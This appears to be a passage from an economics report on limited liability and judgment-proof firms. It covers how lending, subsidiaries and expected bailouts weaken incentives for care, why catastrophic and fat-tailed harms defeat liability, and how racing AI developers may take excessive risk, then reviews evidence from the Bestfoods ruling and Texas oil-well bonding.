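The basic model takes the firm's assets as given, but owners can influence how much victims are able to collect. Taxi and livery accidents in New York City rose by 41 per cent in the 1990s, and many victims could not collect what courts had awarded them. A cab's main asset was its medallion, a licence worth about $275,000. Che and Spier (2008), in *Strategic Judgment Proofing*, report that owners often borrowed so much against their medallions that there was little left to seize. Owners of large fleets also split their cabs among companies with two or three medallions each.

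Che and Spier analyse this with an example. An entrepreneur borrows $300 to buy a taxi medallion, which keeps its value, and will earn $200 by running the taxi. An accident would do $1,000 of harm. Careful driving takes $18 of the entrepreneur's effort and reduces the probability of an accident from 20 to 10 per cent. This prevents $100 of expected harm, so it is worthwhile. The entrepreneur, however, compares the $18 with a tenth of what they would lose in an accident.

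| Loan | Owner must repay | Owner's stake | Value of care to the owner | Does the owner take care? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300, lender paid before victims | $300 | $200 | $20 | Yes |
| $300, victims paid before lender | $333 | $167 | $16.70 | No |
| $300, lender also liable for unpaid harm | $389 | $111 | $11.10 | No |
| $500, lender paid before victims | $500 | $0 | $0 | No |

A secured lender is paid before victims and can always recover the $300 by taking the medallion, so it charges no interest in this example. If victims are paid first, the lender loses everything in an accident and demands a repayment of $333 to compensate. The higher repayment leaves the owner with less to lose in an accident. Secured debt therefore leaves less money for victims after an accident but makes the accident less likely, if the amount borrowed stays the same.

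The owner does better by borrowing more. Borrowing another $200 against the taxi's earnings and spending it at once gives the owner $200 for certain, compared with an expected $180, less $18 of effort, under the smaller loan. A secured lender will supply the full $500 because the medallion and the earnings cover it. The owner then has no stake left to protect, so takes no care.

Che and Spier propose paying secured lenders before victims only for the $300 that the business needs, and paying victims first if the owner borrows more than that. The owner would then gain nothing from the extra borrowing. Courts would need to know how much the business needs, but Che and Spier find that even a badly chosen limit would do better than always paying lenders first or always paying victims first.

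When accidents are rare, the benefit of secured debt almost disappears, but the temptation to borrow too much remains. If the chance of an accident were 0.1 per cent, a lender who would be repaid only after victims were compensated would ask for only about 30 cents more than the $300. Borrowing $500 would still remove the owner's whole stake.

A parent company can achieve the same result as secured debt by owning the valuable equipment and renting it to a subsidiary that does the dangerous work. Victims of the subsidiary then cannot claim the equipment. If a company with $4 billion moved its hazardous plant into a subsidiary with $200 million, the subsidiary would spend nothing on care and the risk would rise from 0.125 per cent to 2 per cent, but the owners' expected costs would fall from $18.9 million to $4 million. Studies of American polluters have measured the effect of this shielding.

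A company can also leave the dangerous step to someone else. According to Che and Spier, the French company Elf Aquitaine decided after an oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico to give up ownership of its oil before it was shipped to American refineries.

### Why making lenders pay can backfire

Making lenders liable for pollution may seem a good remedy, since they often have the money that polluters lack. CERCLA, a 1980 American law on cleaning up hazardous waste, made owners and operators of polluted sites liable, and some courts treated banks as operators. In the 1990 *Fleet Factors* case, a federal appeals court held that a secured lender could be liable if it was able to influence how a borrower handled waste. The court expected lenders to respond by monitoring their borrowers and insisting on better practices.

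*How Liable Should a Lender Be?* (Pitchford, 1995) showed that such a rule could instead cause more accidents. A liable lender will charge more for the loan to cover the damages it may have to pay. The borrower pays this charge only when there is no accident, since after an accident it has nothing left. Avoiding an accident therefore becomes less profitable, and the borrower has less reason to prevent one. The third row of the taxi table shows this effect. In Pitchford's model, it is best to make lenders liable for only part of the harm, or to require owners to put in a minimum amount of their own money.

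The result depends on the lender being unable to see how careful the borrower is. A lender that can see this can make care a condition of the loan. Boyer and Laffont (1995), in *Environmental Protection, Producer Insolvency and Lender Liability*, show that full liability then produces the best level of care and the right amount of lending. They also object that Pitchford treats the owner's wealth as fixed, although a lender might look for a richer owner. In a 2001 reply to critics, Pitchford accepted that the perverse effect is weaker when creditors have bargaining power.

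Evidence from the United States favours the critics. In 1996 Congress protected secured lenders that did not take part in a borrower's daily management, which overturned the *Fleet Factors* test in Alabama, Florida and Georgia. Bellon (2021), in *Fresh Start or Fresh Water*, compared facilities in those three states with facilities elsewhere before and after the change. In the three states, on-site pollution rose 13.7 per cent relative to elsewhere, and firms became 17.54 per cent more likely to break an environmental rule at least once. Production did not change, and neither did air emissions that CERCLA did not cover, so an economic boom is an unlikely explanation. The increase was larger among firms close to bankruptcy, which suggests that lenders had been watching them.

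Lenders also charge for liability, as Pitchford assumed. A 2008 court decision, *Apex Oil*, made it harder for firms to escape some clean-up costs through bankruptcy, which left less for their creditors. *Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2022) found that bond prices fell and lenders charged more for loans after the decision.

Bellon's results concern routine pollution, which a lender can measure. A lender would find it much harder to judge how well a borrower is preventing an accident that has never happened. Lender liability could still stop some projects that should not go ahead. At the hazardous plant with $1 billion in assets, a fully liable lender would charge about $45 million a year for the harm the company could not pay. That would reduce the owner's stake by less than 5 per cent, so the owner would take hardly any more care.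 The charge would close the plant that earns $20 million, which should close, but it would also close the one that earns $40 million, which would be worth running with proper care.

Che and Spier apply the same reasoning to outside shareholders. If passive investors were liable for accidents, they would demand a larger share of the company in return for their money. The founder who runs it would then have a smaller stake and less reason to be careful. This argument for limited liability does not depend on the cost of collecting from shareholders. It fails if the investors can control the founder, as a parent company can control its subsidiary.

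### Expecting a rescue

A government may save a company whose collapse would do further damage, as Japan did with the operator of the Fukushima nuclear plant. People have less incentive to take care when they expect the state to cover part of a loss, an effect that *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* calls "charity hazard". Governments cannot credibly promise to let an essential industry fail or to leave disaster victims without help.

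The prospect of a rescue weakens the owners' incentive to take care if it would let them keep their shares. If they expect to keep them with probability r after a disaster, they stand to lose only (1 − r)A on average. At the hazardous plant, a 50 per cent chance of such a rescue would cut the company's spending on care from $6.9 million to $3.5 million and double the risk to 1 per cent. A rescue that kept the plant running but wiped out its shareholders would not have this effect, and neither would payments to victims alone, because the owners would still lose everything. However, people who expected such payments might press less hard for safety.

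Rescuing lenders removes a different safeguard, because lenders who expect the government to repay them have no reason to charge a company more for taking risks or to restrict what it does.

A government could reduce the problem by charging companies for its protection according to the risk they pose. In practice, it often charges too little or fails to match the charge to the risk. The American backstop for terrorism insurance charges insurers essentially flat rates, and only after an attack, so those that take greater risks do not pay more. Expected rescue is unusual because it may matter more as the harm grows, since a government is more likely to step in after a national disaster than after a factory fire.

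### How each condition changes the result

| Condition | Effect on risk, compared with the basic model | When harm is rare and huge |
|---|---|---|
| Care uses money victims could have claimed | Higher if the firm would spend more on care than it expects to pay victims; otherwise lower, sometimes with too much care | Almost disappears |
| Care limits damage instead of preventing accidents | Higher, often with no care at all | Persists, and grows as accidents become rarer |
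| High franchise value | Lower, sometimes with too much care | Persists, but does not grow with the harm |
| Firm close to failure for other reasons | Usually higher | Persists |
| Reputation with customers | Lower, mainly when customers are the victims | Adds little if the accident bankrupts the firm |
| Managers fear for their careers or freedom | Lower | Weakens, because they will probably leave first |
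| Managers share in gains but not losses | Higher | Persists |
| Secured debt, with borrowing held fixed | Lower | Almost disappears |
| Extra secured borrowing paid out to owners | Higher | Persists |
| Hazards placed in thin subsidiaries | Higher | Persists |
| Lenders liable, and able to observe care | Lower | Persists only if they can judge rare risks |
| Lenders liable, but unable to observe care | Higher for projects that go ahead, though fewer do | Depends on expected unpaid harm relative to the owner's stake |
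| Owners expect a rescue | Higher | Persists, and may grow |

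## What changes when the harm is very large or has no clear bound

The plant in the earlier examples could do $10 billion of harm, ten times the company's assets of $1 billion. If it could do $1 trillion of harm instead, the best level of care would more than double, but the company would still spend only $6.9 million.

### A trillion-dollar accident

The company spends more on care as the possible harm grows, but only up to the amount of harm it could pay for. It would spend $3.5 million on care if an accident would do $500 million of harm, and $6.9 million if the harm would be $1 billion or more. The law professor Gabriel Weil makes the same point in *Your AI Breaks It?* about an AI system that might kill a million people and bankrupt its developer.

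The best level of care keeps rising as the harm grows. For a $1 trillion accident it is 5 ln 4,000, or about $41.5 million, which leaves a risk of 0.0005 per cent. The company leaves a risk of 0.5 per cent, a thousand times higher, which makes the expected harm $5 billion a year. Spending another $34.5 million on care would prevent almost all of that harm.

Now suppose that the law made the shareholders fully liable, and that they own $50 billion altogether, including the company. They would have the company spend 5 ln 200, or about $26.5 million, and the risk would fall to 0.01 per cent. That is a fiftieth of the risk under limited liability, but still twenty times the best level, because even these shareholders own far less than $1 trillion.

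| Harm from an accident | Care and risk with limited liability | Care and risk if shareholders with $50 billion are liable | Best care and risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $6.9 million, 0.5% | $6.9 million, 0.5% | $6.9 million, 0.5% |
| $10 billion | $6.9 million, 0.5% | $18.4 million, 0.05% | $18.4 million, 0.05% |
| $1 trillion | $6.9 million, 0.5% | $26.5 million, 0.01% | $41.5 million, 0.0005% |
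| $100 trillion | $6.9 million, 0.5% | $26.5 million, 0.01% | $64.5 million, 0.000005% |

For the $1 trillion accident, limited liability accounts for about 57 per cent of the shortfall in spending on care but 98 per cent of the avoidable expected harm, because the first precautions reduce the risk most. Removing it at this plant would be well worthwhile, even though the shareholders could pay only a twentieth of the damages. For a $100 trillion accident, the same reform would still leave $10 billion of expected harm a year. If halving the risk required doubling the spending on care, shareholder liability would cut the risk to about a seventh of its level, instead of a fiftieth.

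Limited liability can also distort the choice between different kinds of accident. Imagine two designs for the plant that cost the same. One has a 1 per cent chance of causing $2 billion of harm, and the other has a 0.9 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion. Either accident would ruin the company, so it prefers the second design, which is slightly less likely to fail. That choice raises expected harm from $20 million to $9 billion. Shareholders who were liable with their $50 billion could not cover a trillion-dollar accident, but they would still choose the first design, because it would cost them $20 million on average and the second would cost them $450 million.

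### When nobody knows the worst case

Often nobody can say how much harm an accident would do. Suppose that every accident does at least $1 billion of harm, and that the probability of it doing more than l billion is 1/l. One accident in ten then does more than $10 billion, one in a thousand does more than $1 trillion, and so on without limit. Let L be the harm in billions of dollars. The average harm per accident is:

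E[L] = 1 + ∫₁^∞ (1/l) dl = ∞

The integral has no finite value because the larger accidents become rarer only as fast as they become worse. A firm with assets of A billion dollars pays either the harm or A, whichever is smaller, so its average payment is finite:

E[min(L, A)] = 1 + ln A

A firm with $1 trillion therefore expects to pay $(1 + ln 1000) billion, or about $7.9 billion, per accident. It could pay in full after 999 accidents out of 1,000, so observers would probably never see from its record that it was judgment-proof. If it were ten times richer, its average payment would rise by only $2.3 billion.

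No real accident can do infinite damage in dollars, and limiting the harm changes the result. If an accident could do at most $100 trillion of harm, the average harm would be $12.5 billion, and the firm with $1 trillion would expect to pay nearly two-thirds of that. The result depends heavily on how fast the probability of an accident falls as its size increases.

| Probability that harm exceeds l billion dollars | Average harm with no limit | Average harm if it cannot exceed $100 trillion | Average payment by a firm with $1 trillion |
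|---|---|---|---|
| 1/√l | Infinite | $631 billion | $62 billion |
| 1/l | Infinite | $12.5 billion | $7.9 billion |
| 1/l² | $2 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion |

A firm with $10 billion would expect to pay 95 per cent of the harm in the last row, while a firm with $1 trillion would expect to pay only about a tenth of it in the first. Very large accidents are too rare for anyone to learn from experience which row applies.

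Economists have argued about this problem mainly in connection with climate change. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, calls a probability distribution fat-tailed if the probability of extreme outcomes falls more slowly than exponentially. Fat tails arise naturally when people must estimate from limited experience how widely outcomes vary. Their estimate may be too low, so they should give extreme outcomes more probability than a bell curve would. Weitzman's "dismal theorem" combines fat tails with the usual assumption that an extra dollar matters more the poorer people are. In the theorem, as disasters get worse, their probability falls more slowly than the harm to human welfare rises, so the expected value of preventing them has no upper limit.

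Ordinary evidence reveals little about how likely extreme outcomes are. *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck, 2010) compares two probability distributions for global warming, one fat-tailed and one thin-tailed. Both give a chance of about 10 per cent that the world warms by 4.5°C or more, but the chance of at least 20°C is 1.7 per cent under the fat-tailed distribution and 0.0045 per cent under the thin-tailed one.

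Pindyck nevertheless rejects the theorem's conclusion. He argues that an extra dollar cannot be infinitely valuable, even to someone close to starvation, and that any upper limit on its value makes the expected gain from prevention finite. With such a limit, a thin-tailed distribution can even justify more spending than a fat-tailed one. Weitzman had anticipated this reply. He argued that an upper limit replaces infinity with a large number that depends on where the analyst sets the limit, and that nobody knows where to set it.

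In *Testing the Dismal Theorem*, Anthoff and Tol (2022) found a way to test the theorem by using a finite set of cost estimates to estimate how fat the tail is. Two of the three climate models they examined did not support the theorem, and the third did when future losses were discounted at a low rate. Earlier published estimates gave it qualified support. Fat tails are therefore a real possibility for climate costs, but a poorly understood risk does not necessarily have a fat tail.

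Weitzman would set the problem aside only if we had solid knowledge that the total damage is limited. The explosives truck meets this condition because it can destroy only what is near it, but a self-spreading virus or a very capable AI system may not meet it. The dispute matters for what society should spend on prevention, but much less for what a firm will spend, because the firm pays for losses only up to the value of its assets. If scientists discovered that the worst outcomes were ten times more likely than they had thought, the best level of care for society could rise steeply while the firm's own incentive to take care barely changed.

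### When nobody is left to sue

Liability also depends on victims and courts surviving the accident. Weil observes that nobody could sue over human extinction, and that a smaller catastrophe might still leave the legal system unable to function.

If a disaster destroyed the courts but spared the company, its owners would lose nothing, so the threat of damages would not lead them to take any care. If it destroyed the company as well, they would lose their $1 billion without any lawsuit, so they would spend the same $6.9 million on care as before. If it killed everyone, they would lose their houses and their lives too. Limited liability protects shareholders from creditors, so repealing it would not make them more careful about a disaster that leaves no creditors.

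Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that liability could still deter some unsurvivable accidents, because a developer launching an AI system cannot know in advance whether a failure would be survivable. If the same fault could cause either a survivable disaster or an unsurvivable one, precautions taken for fear of lawsuits over the first would also make the second less likely. This argument is weaker where the two need different precautions, or where survivable failures are rare. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, says that his own proposal to charge developers extra damages for near misses is also weaker where survivable failures are rare.

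### Would owners who could die too be careful enough?

A natural reply is that if a technology could kill everyone, a firm's shareholders and managers should want it to be safe even without the threat of a lawsuit, because it could kill them and their families too.

This fear would have some effect. Suppose an accident at the plant could kill everyone, 100 people control the company, each values their own life at $1 billion, and the shareholders' wealth is still $50 billion. Together they stand to lose $150 billion, so they would spend about $32 million on care and cut the risk to 0.0033 per cent, far below the 0.5 per cent that limited liability produces when the accident is survivable.

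The owners' concern for their own loss is also far from enough, because it leaves out everyone else's. In a world of eight billion people, a 0.0033 per cent risk means about 270,000 expected deaths a year. If each life is worth only $1 million, the total harm if everyone died is $8,000 trillion, and the best level of care costs about $86 million. The owners would still run over 50,000 times the best level of risk. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) makes the same argument with an AI developer who thinks a new model has a 1 per cent chance of being dangerous. The developer cares a great deal about humanity's future, but cancelling the project would ruin their career, and they do not value 1 per cent of that future more than their career.

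Self-interest can still justify a great deal of safety spending when people act together. American regulators value a life at about $10 million, so an average American should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 per cent risk of death. On this basis, Jones (2025) finds in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that in most scenarios it is worth spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year on reducing the risk from AI, even if people care nothing for future generations. But this calculation is for a society whose members share the cost and the benefit. A person who paid alone would bear the whole cost and receive only a tiny share of the benefit.

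An owner could accept a much larger risk than society would. If a life is valued at $10 million, an owner would accept a 1 per cent risk of death for $100,000. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) calculate that a planner acting for everyone would accept a one-off extinction risk of at most 0.28 per cent, even in return for all the growth that advanced AI might bring.

Owners' fear of death also does little to prevent disasters that most people would survive. If an accident killed a million of the world's 8 billion people at random, each owner would have a 1 in 8,000 chance of dying. If a life is valued at $10 million, each owner's expected loss would be $1,250, while the total harm would be $10 trillion.

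### Racing towards a shared disaster

The calculation for the plant assumed that its owners alone controlled the risk. When several firms compete, each may believe that a rival will cause the disaster anyway. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes engineers at an AI company who expect to die but think their own work hardly changes the odds, so they might as well earn a high salary in the meantime. In a discussion of the essay *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, a commenter accepted this reasoning for an ordinary employee but doubted that it applies to a chief executive, who can redirect the whole company.

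Tan's model shows how the reasoning could hold even for the people in charge. Suppose two AI developers are each ready to launch a system. The first to launch has a 90 per cent chance of a prize worth $100 billion and a 10 per cent chance of ruining both. A developer that expects its rival to launch anyway faces the same 10 per cent chance of ruin whether it goes first or waits, so going first leaves it $90 billion better off on average, however terrible the ruin would be.

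Tan calculates that liability equal to the combined cost of ruin to both developers could remove the incentive to launch too early. No company could pay that much, so this remedy also has the judgment-proof problem. Tan's other remedy, making the winner share the prize, does not require anyone to pay for the disaster.

The cancellation disappears if one firm's restraint makes the other slow down. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that choose how fast to advance while safety research improves at its own pace. The firms race forever when the risk of disaster is low, but a high enough shared risk prevents this because each firm gains too much from a slower pace. Keeping to that slower pace is harder when firms can hide what their systems can do.

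Li Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate the effect of the race from the effect of ignoring harm to others. In his model, a catastrophe destroys the future value of every AI developer, but each developer counts only its own share of the extra danger it creates. Three competing developers take 18 months to go from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common rule chosen to serve the developers' joint interests would lengthen this to 69 months and cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 per cent to 4.1 per cent. Gan takes the 75 per cent as an assumption from a published scenario, and sets the strength of competition so that the model reproduces the assumed speed.

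The common rule in this model ignores every loss outside the companies. The developers' own stakes justify most of the caution, but competition stops them from acting on those stakes. Ending the contest for the prize first would close more than 90 per cent of the gap between the two probabilities. The share falls to 65 per cent when Gan averages over the order in which he removes the two causes, and to 44 per cent if the initial probability of catastrophe is 25 per cent. Limited liability plays no part in any of these results.

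### Three causes that look alike

Too little care therefore doesn't prove moral hazard. At the plant with $10 billion of possible harm, three different companies would each spend $6.9 million on care instead of $18.4 million.

| Company's assets | What it would owe after an accident | What it believes about the risk | Cause of the low spending | What would correct it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | All the harm | The truth | Moral hazard from too few assets | Putting more of the owners' money at stake |
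| $20 billion | A tenth of the harm | The truth | A plain externality | Making it pay for the rest |
| $20 billion | All the harm | A tenth of the true risk | Honest error | Better information, or a rule that requires more care |

An externality is a cost that falls on people outside the decision. Limited liability creates one when a company cannot pay what it owes, but a company that can pay also creates one whenever the law does not make it pay. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers have less reason to prevent harm that is widely spread, delayed or hard to trace. For example, victims of non-consensual intimate images bear costs that the makers of the software do not. Weil adds election interference, which would seldom give anyone grounds to sue. He also points out that the benefits of safety research spread to competitors, so even a company that could pay for every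 accident would do too little of it.

Misjudging a risk can be just as dangerous, because owners who underestimate it will not fear it even if it threatens their own lives. Companies that build a dangerous technology may also tend to be run by optimists, since people who think the danger is great are less likely to start or join them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* lists overconfidence and the winner's curse (the tendency of the most optimistic bidder to win) among the AI industry's problems. But optimism cannot fully explain why companies take these risks, since the heads of several leading AI companies have publicly called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority.

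An experiment suggests that competition can produce unsafe choices without any such error. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind, and they responded to their opponent's last move. Attitudes to risk alone could not explain this pattern. The experiment was a simplified game, so it does not measure how strong the effect is in real companies.

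The causes also multiply each other's effects. If the company with $1 billion in assets believed the risk was a tenth of its true size, it would act as if it had only $100 million to lose and would spend nothing on care. Correcting either problem alone would raise its spending, but not to the best level.

### When limited liability is to blame

Limited liability is the main cause of excessive risk when a company cannot pay for the harm but its owners could. This holds only if victims can prove their claims and collect, and the people in charge understand the risk. The plant with $10 billion of possible harm and shareholders worth $50 billion is such a case, because making those shareholders liable would bring care up to the best level.

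Limited liability is one of several causes of excessive risk-taking when the harm exceeds even the owners' wealth, or when competition or optimism also encourages risk. Removing it may still be worthwhile, as it was for the trillion-dollar accident. But if a company faces rivals that will launch anyway, making its owners bear more of the loss may change its decision very little.

Limited liability makes no difference when the company can pay in full, when its owners have no other assets to lose, when victims could not win a claim against anyone, or when the disaster leaves no courts or claimants.

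A single company may face all of these cases. An AI developer might have assets of $500 billion and shareholders who own several trillion dollars of other property. If its system caused a $20 billion cyberattack, the company could pay all the damages, and limited liability would make no difference. If the system helped someone start a pandemic that did $2 trillion of harm, the shareholders would keep their other property and victims would not be fully compensated. If it caused human extinction, the shareholders would lose everything with or without limited liability.

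## Evidence from pollution, oil wells and laboratory experiments

Shavell's model predicts that a firm that cannot pay for the harm it might do will take too little care and take on dangerous work too readily. Comparing rich firms with poor ones tests this poorly, because they differ in many other ways. Researchers have learned more from changes in American law that altered how much some polluters, but not others, stood to lose.

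### A ruling that protected parent companies

Ott II, which ran a chemical plant near Muskegon, Michigan, went bankrupt and left a clean-up bill that Sussman (2019), in *Discussion*, puts at "well into the tens of millions of dollars". Ott II's parent company, CPC, was still in business, and the authorities sued to make it pay under CERCLA, the 1980 law on hazardous waste. The Supreme Court decided the case in 1998 as *United States v. Bestfoods*.

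Clean-up bills often exceed what a polluter owns. Akey and Appel report that cleaning up a site on the government's priority list costs an average of $43 million, and that some claims run into billions. The government claimed $4.8 billion from the chemical company Lyondell, which filed for bankruptcy, and recovered only a fraction of it.

This ruling, mentioned earlier, stopped lower courts from making a parent pay merely because it could control its subsidiary. A parent would now pay only if it had run the polluting plant itself or if there were ordinary grounds for piercing the corporate veil, such as fraud. Parents gained protection in regions where courts had used the control test or a slightly narrower one. These regions held about half of the plants that Akey and Appel studied. Little changed in the other regions, where courts had already required the ordinary grounds.

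Akey and Appel used difference-in-differences, a method that compares how two groups change over time. Suppose that pollution falls from 100 to 98 in the regions where parent companies gained protection and from 100 to 92 elsewhere. If pollution in the first group would also have fallen to 92 without the ruling, the ruling added 6, even though pollution fell. This estimate is right only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the ruling. Nobody can observe that, but the groups had followed similar paths before the ruling, which makes it more believable.

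The data cover about 7,000 parent companies from 1994 to 2003, with an average of 2.8 plants each. In their main tests, Akey and Appel compared plants under the two sets of rules that belonged to the same parent, and plants that released the same chemical. They focused on waste released into the ground because CERCLA clean-ups deal with this kind of waste. In the five years after the ruling, these releases rose by 5 to 9 per cent at the affected plants relative to the others.

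The plants also took less care. They cut waste-reducing changes to the production process, such as modifying equipment, by 15 to 17 per cent. Akey and Appel found no change in cheaper measures such as better record-keeping, and no detectable change in output or employment. They suggest that preventing ground pollution mostly involves fixed costs. A company that does not buy a piece of equipment saves the same amount however much it produces, so the saving gives it no reason to produce more. The findings therefore support Shavell's prediction about care but provide no evidence for his prediction about activity levels.

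Several checks make a regional boom or a change in local attitudes an unlikely explanation. Releases did not rise at plants without a parent company, which had nothing to gain from the ruling. Air and water pollution did not change detectably. The result also held when Akey and Appel left out each region in turn, and when they compared only plants in neighbouring states. In a 2018 draft, they also found no robust evidence that companies had moved polluting work from one plant to another. The study's main limitation is that the law varied between only eleven court regions, so it has fewer independent comparisons than its half a million observations.

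Investors may have noticed the change too. In the days around the Supreme Court hearing, parent companies with many plants in the affected regions gained about 0.8 to 1.5 per cent in value relative to other parents. Their shares did not react to the decision itself. Akey and Appel think investors had already guessed the outcome from the judges' questions. This is plausible, but a reaction on one of two possible dates is modest evidence.

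### Which companies responded

A parent's protection matters only when its subsidiary cannot pay. If moral hazard explains the result, the effect should be strongest at financially weak subsidiaries. Akey and Appel tested this by dividing the plants according to how promptly they had paid their suppliers before the ruling. Both the increase in pollution and the fall in prevention came from the plants that had paid less promptly.

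The estimated increase in pollution also varied with the parent's finances. It was about three times as large for the half of parents closer to financial distress, and more than four times as large for parents that were already cleaning up a polluted site. These companies may have needed the money for more urgent bills.

Some executive pay packages, especially those with many share options, become more valuable when the share price swings more widely. The increase in pollution came from companies whose executives had more pay of this kind. How much their pay depended on the level of the share price made no such difference. This fits the earlier example of the chemical company's manager, who adopted a dangerous process once the owners offered a share of the gains.

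These comparisons are less reliable than the main one. Akey and Appel warn that the groups also differed in other ways, and several of the gaps between them are statistically significant only by a lenient standard. Still, the pattern matches what the theory predicts, and a general loosening of environmental standards would not obviously produce it.

The subsidiaries also became financially weaker. The share with a high-risk credit score rose by about one percentage point, from an average of 4.3 per cent. This may be because parents left less money in them or because extra pollution brought penalties. Akey and Appel could not tell whether more subsidiaries went out of business, because so few did in any year.

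### Did pollution really rise?

The figure of 5 to 9 per cent is less certain than it looks because it describes the average logarithm of pounds released plus one, and total pounds could have changed differently. Akey and Appel used this measure because more than four-fifths of the observations show no release to the ground, while a few show enormous ones. Taking logarithms stops a few giant polluters from dominating the results, and adding one is necessary because zero has no logarithm.

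The measure rises by 2.4 when a plant goes from releasing nothing to releasing 10 pounds, but by only 0.7 when a plant goes from 100,000 pounds to 200,000, an increase 10,000 times as large. The unit also matters, because in tons the first change would raise the measure by only 0.005, while the second would still raise it by about 0.7.

Cohn, Liu and Wardlaw (2022), in *Count (and Count-Like) Data in Finance*, reanalysed the simplest version of Akey and Appel's test with their own data. They used Poisson regression, which estimates the proportional change in average pounds and can handle zeros. The estimate changed from a rise of about 5 per cent to a fall of about 5 per cent. The new estimate's margin of error runs from a fall of 27 per cent to a rise of 25 per cent, so these data cannot establish whether total pollution rose, nor do they show that the ruling had no effect.

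The problem is common. Fitzgerald, Adema and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Robustness and Publication Bias in Log-Like Specifications*, reanalysed 46 papers whose main claims relied on similar transformations. Between 14 and 37 per cent of the estimates gained or lost statistical significance, depending on how they changed the method.

Some of Akey and Appel's findings avoid this difficulty because they concern yes-or-no outcomes, which do not depend on how anyone measures pollution. One is that plants became less likely to modify their processes to reduce waste. Another concerns whether a plant released a chemical into the ground at all. Among plants with publicly traded parents, the probability of this rose by about 3 percentage points, from an average of 16 per cent. Across all plants it rose by only 0.8 points, and that result was not robust. The evidence that companies took less care is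 therefore stronger than the evidence that they polluted more.

The effect may also have been temporary. Sussman suggests that legislators and regulators, who understood the problem, may have responded after the study period. But a separate law on waste at working plants stayed in force throughout, so companies cut back on prevention even though regulators still oversaw them.

Bellon's study of lenders, described earlier, also found more pollution and rule-breaking after Congress protected banks from clean-up costs. Akey and Appel cite Anna Alberini and David Austin's *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (2002), which associates strict liability with fewer environmental accidents. This evidence is weaker because places that adopt strict liability may differ in other ways from places that do not. Akey and Appel also draw on Ohlrogge's research on clean-up debts in bankruptcy. These debts rank roughly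 alongside junior debt, and a bankrupt company can often escape them, particularly if a single subsidiary owes them. A polluter close to bankruptcy therefore has reason to expect that it will never pay for the clean-up.

### Making oil producers post bonds

*Bestfoods* reduced what some owners could lose, but Texas increased it for its oil and gas producers. The results in Texas bear on both of Shavell's predictions.

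When a well stops producing, its owner is supposed to seal it so it does not leak methane or contaminate groundwater. Sealing a well typically costs $20,000 to $180,000, according to *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*, a digest from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER). Many producers could not easily afford that. In the late 1990s, the smallest fifth of producers in Texas each earned less than about $27,000 a year, in 2010 dollars. If such a producer went bankrupt, it left an "orphan" well for the state to deal with.

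In 2001 the Texas legislature required every producer to post a bond, which is money or a guarantee that the state can claim if the producer does not clean up. The rule took effect in March 2002, and each producer had to comply at its next annual licence renewal. The state regulator sets the renewal months, so producers could not choose when to comply. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used these staggered dates to measure the bonds' effects. For output, he could compare, in the same month, producers that already had bonds with producers that did not yet need them.

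Many small producers left the industry. The following figures, from Boomhower's online appendix, cover firms that were already producing before 1997. Each year runs from March to February.

| Size of producer | Left in the year before the rule (2001) | Left as the rule took effect (2002) | Left in the year after (2003) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
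| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

The rule hardly affected the largest producers, which could already pay for their wells. Exits in 2003 were lower than before the rule, so some of the producers that exited in 2002 would probably have left soon anyway. A fall in the oil price cannot easily explain the jump, because the exit rate in Texas rose by 7.5 percentage points relative to neighbouring Louisiana, where producers faced the same market.

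Output fell by about 5 per cent among the smallest four-fifths of producers when they became bonded. The same test in the three years before and the three years after found a fall of only 1 per cent, too small to distinguish from zero. Much of the lost output moved to other firms. About 9 per cent of the leases held by the smallest three-fifths of producers were transferred in a normal year, compared with nearly 16 per cent in 2002. Among their more productive leases, the share rose from about 4 per cent to 13 per cent.

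Boomhower found that most of the production went to larger firms with better environmental records. Some high-cost production stopped, and he suggests that it may have done society more harm than good. Shavell's second prediction implies this result. Some of the small producers resembled the hypothetical plant that earned $20 million a year, which was profitable for its owners only because other people would bear most of the cost of an accident.

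Environmental outcomes also improved, although the evidence is stronger for some measures than for others. Departing firms left about 16 orphan wells a month before the rule and about 3 afterwards. Their orphan wells per lease fell by 65 per cent. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about a quarter. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), the improvement came from small drillers, and large ones showed no meaningful change. Blowouts, in which a well erupts out of control, fell by 69 per cent relative to the number of active drilling rigs.

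The figure for orphan wells shows that producers found it harder to avoid a bill they were certain to face. It is less informative about accidents such as blowouts, for which the evidence is weakest. Blowouts in Texas fell by 51 per cent compared with Louisiana, but the margin of error runs from about 5 to about 97 per cent. Boomhower could not reliably match blowouts to individual producers, so he used statewide totals and could not show that small firms caused the fall. He also measured the change from June 2001, when the legislature passed the law, nine months before the first producer needed a bond under it. He checked the other rules that Texas introduced in those two years and found them mostly procedural.

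The bonds had these effects even though they fell far short of the cost of cleaning up. The size of a bond depends on how many wells a company has, according to the Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift*. Texas holds $565 million in bonds, less than 2 per cent of the estimated $37.9 billion cost of plugging and cleaning up its wells, based on figures in ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death*.

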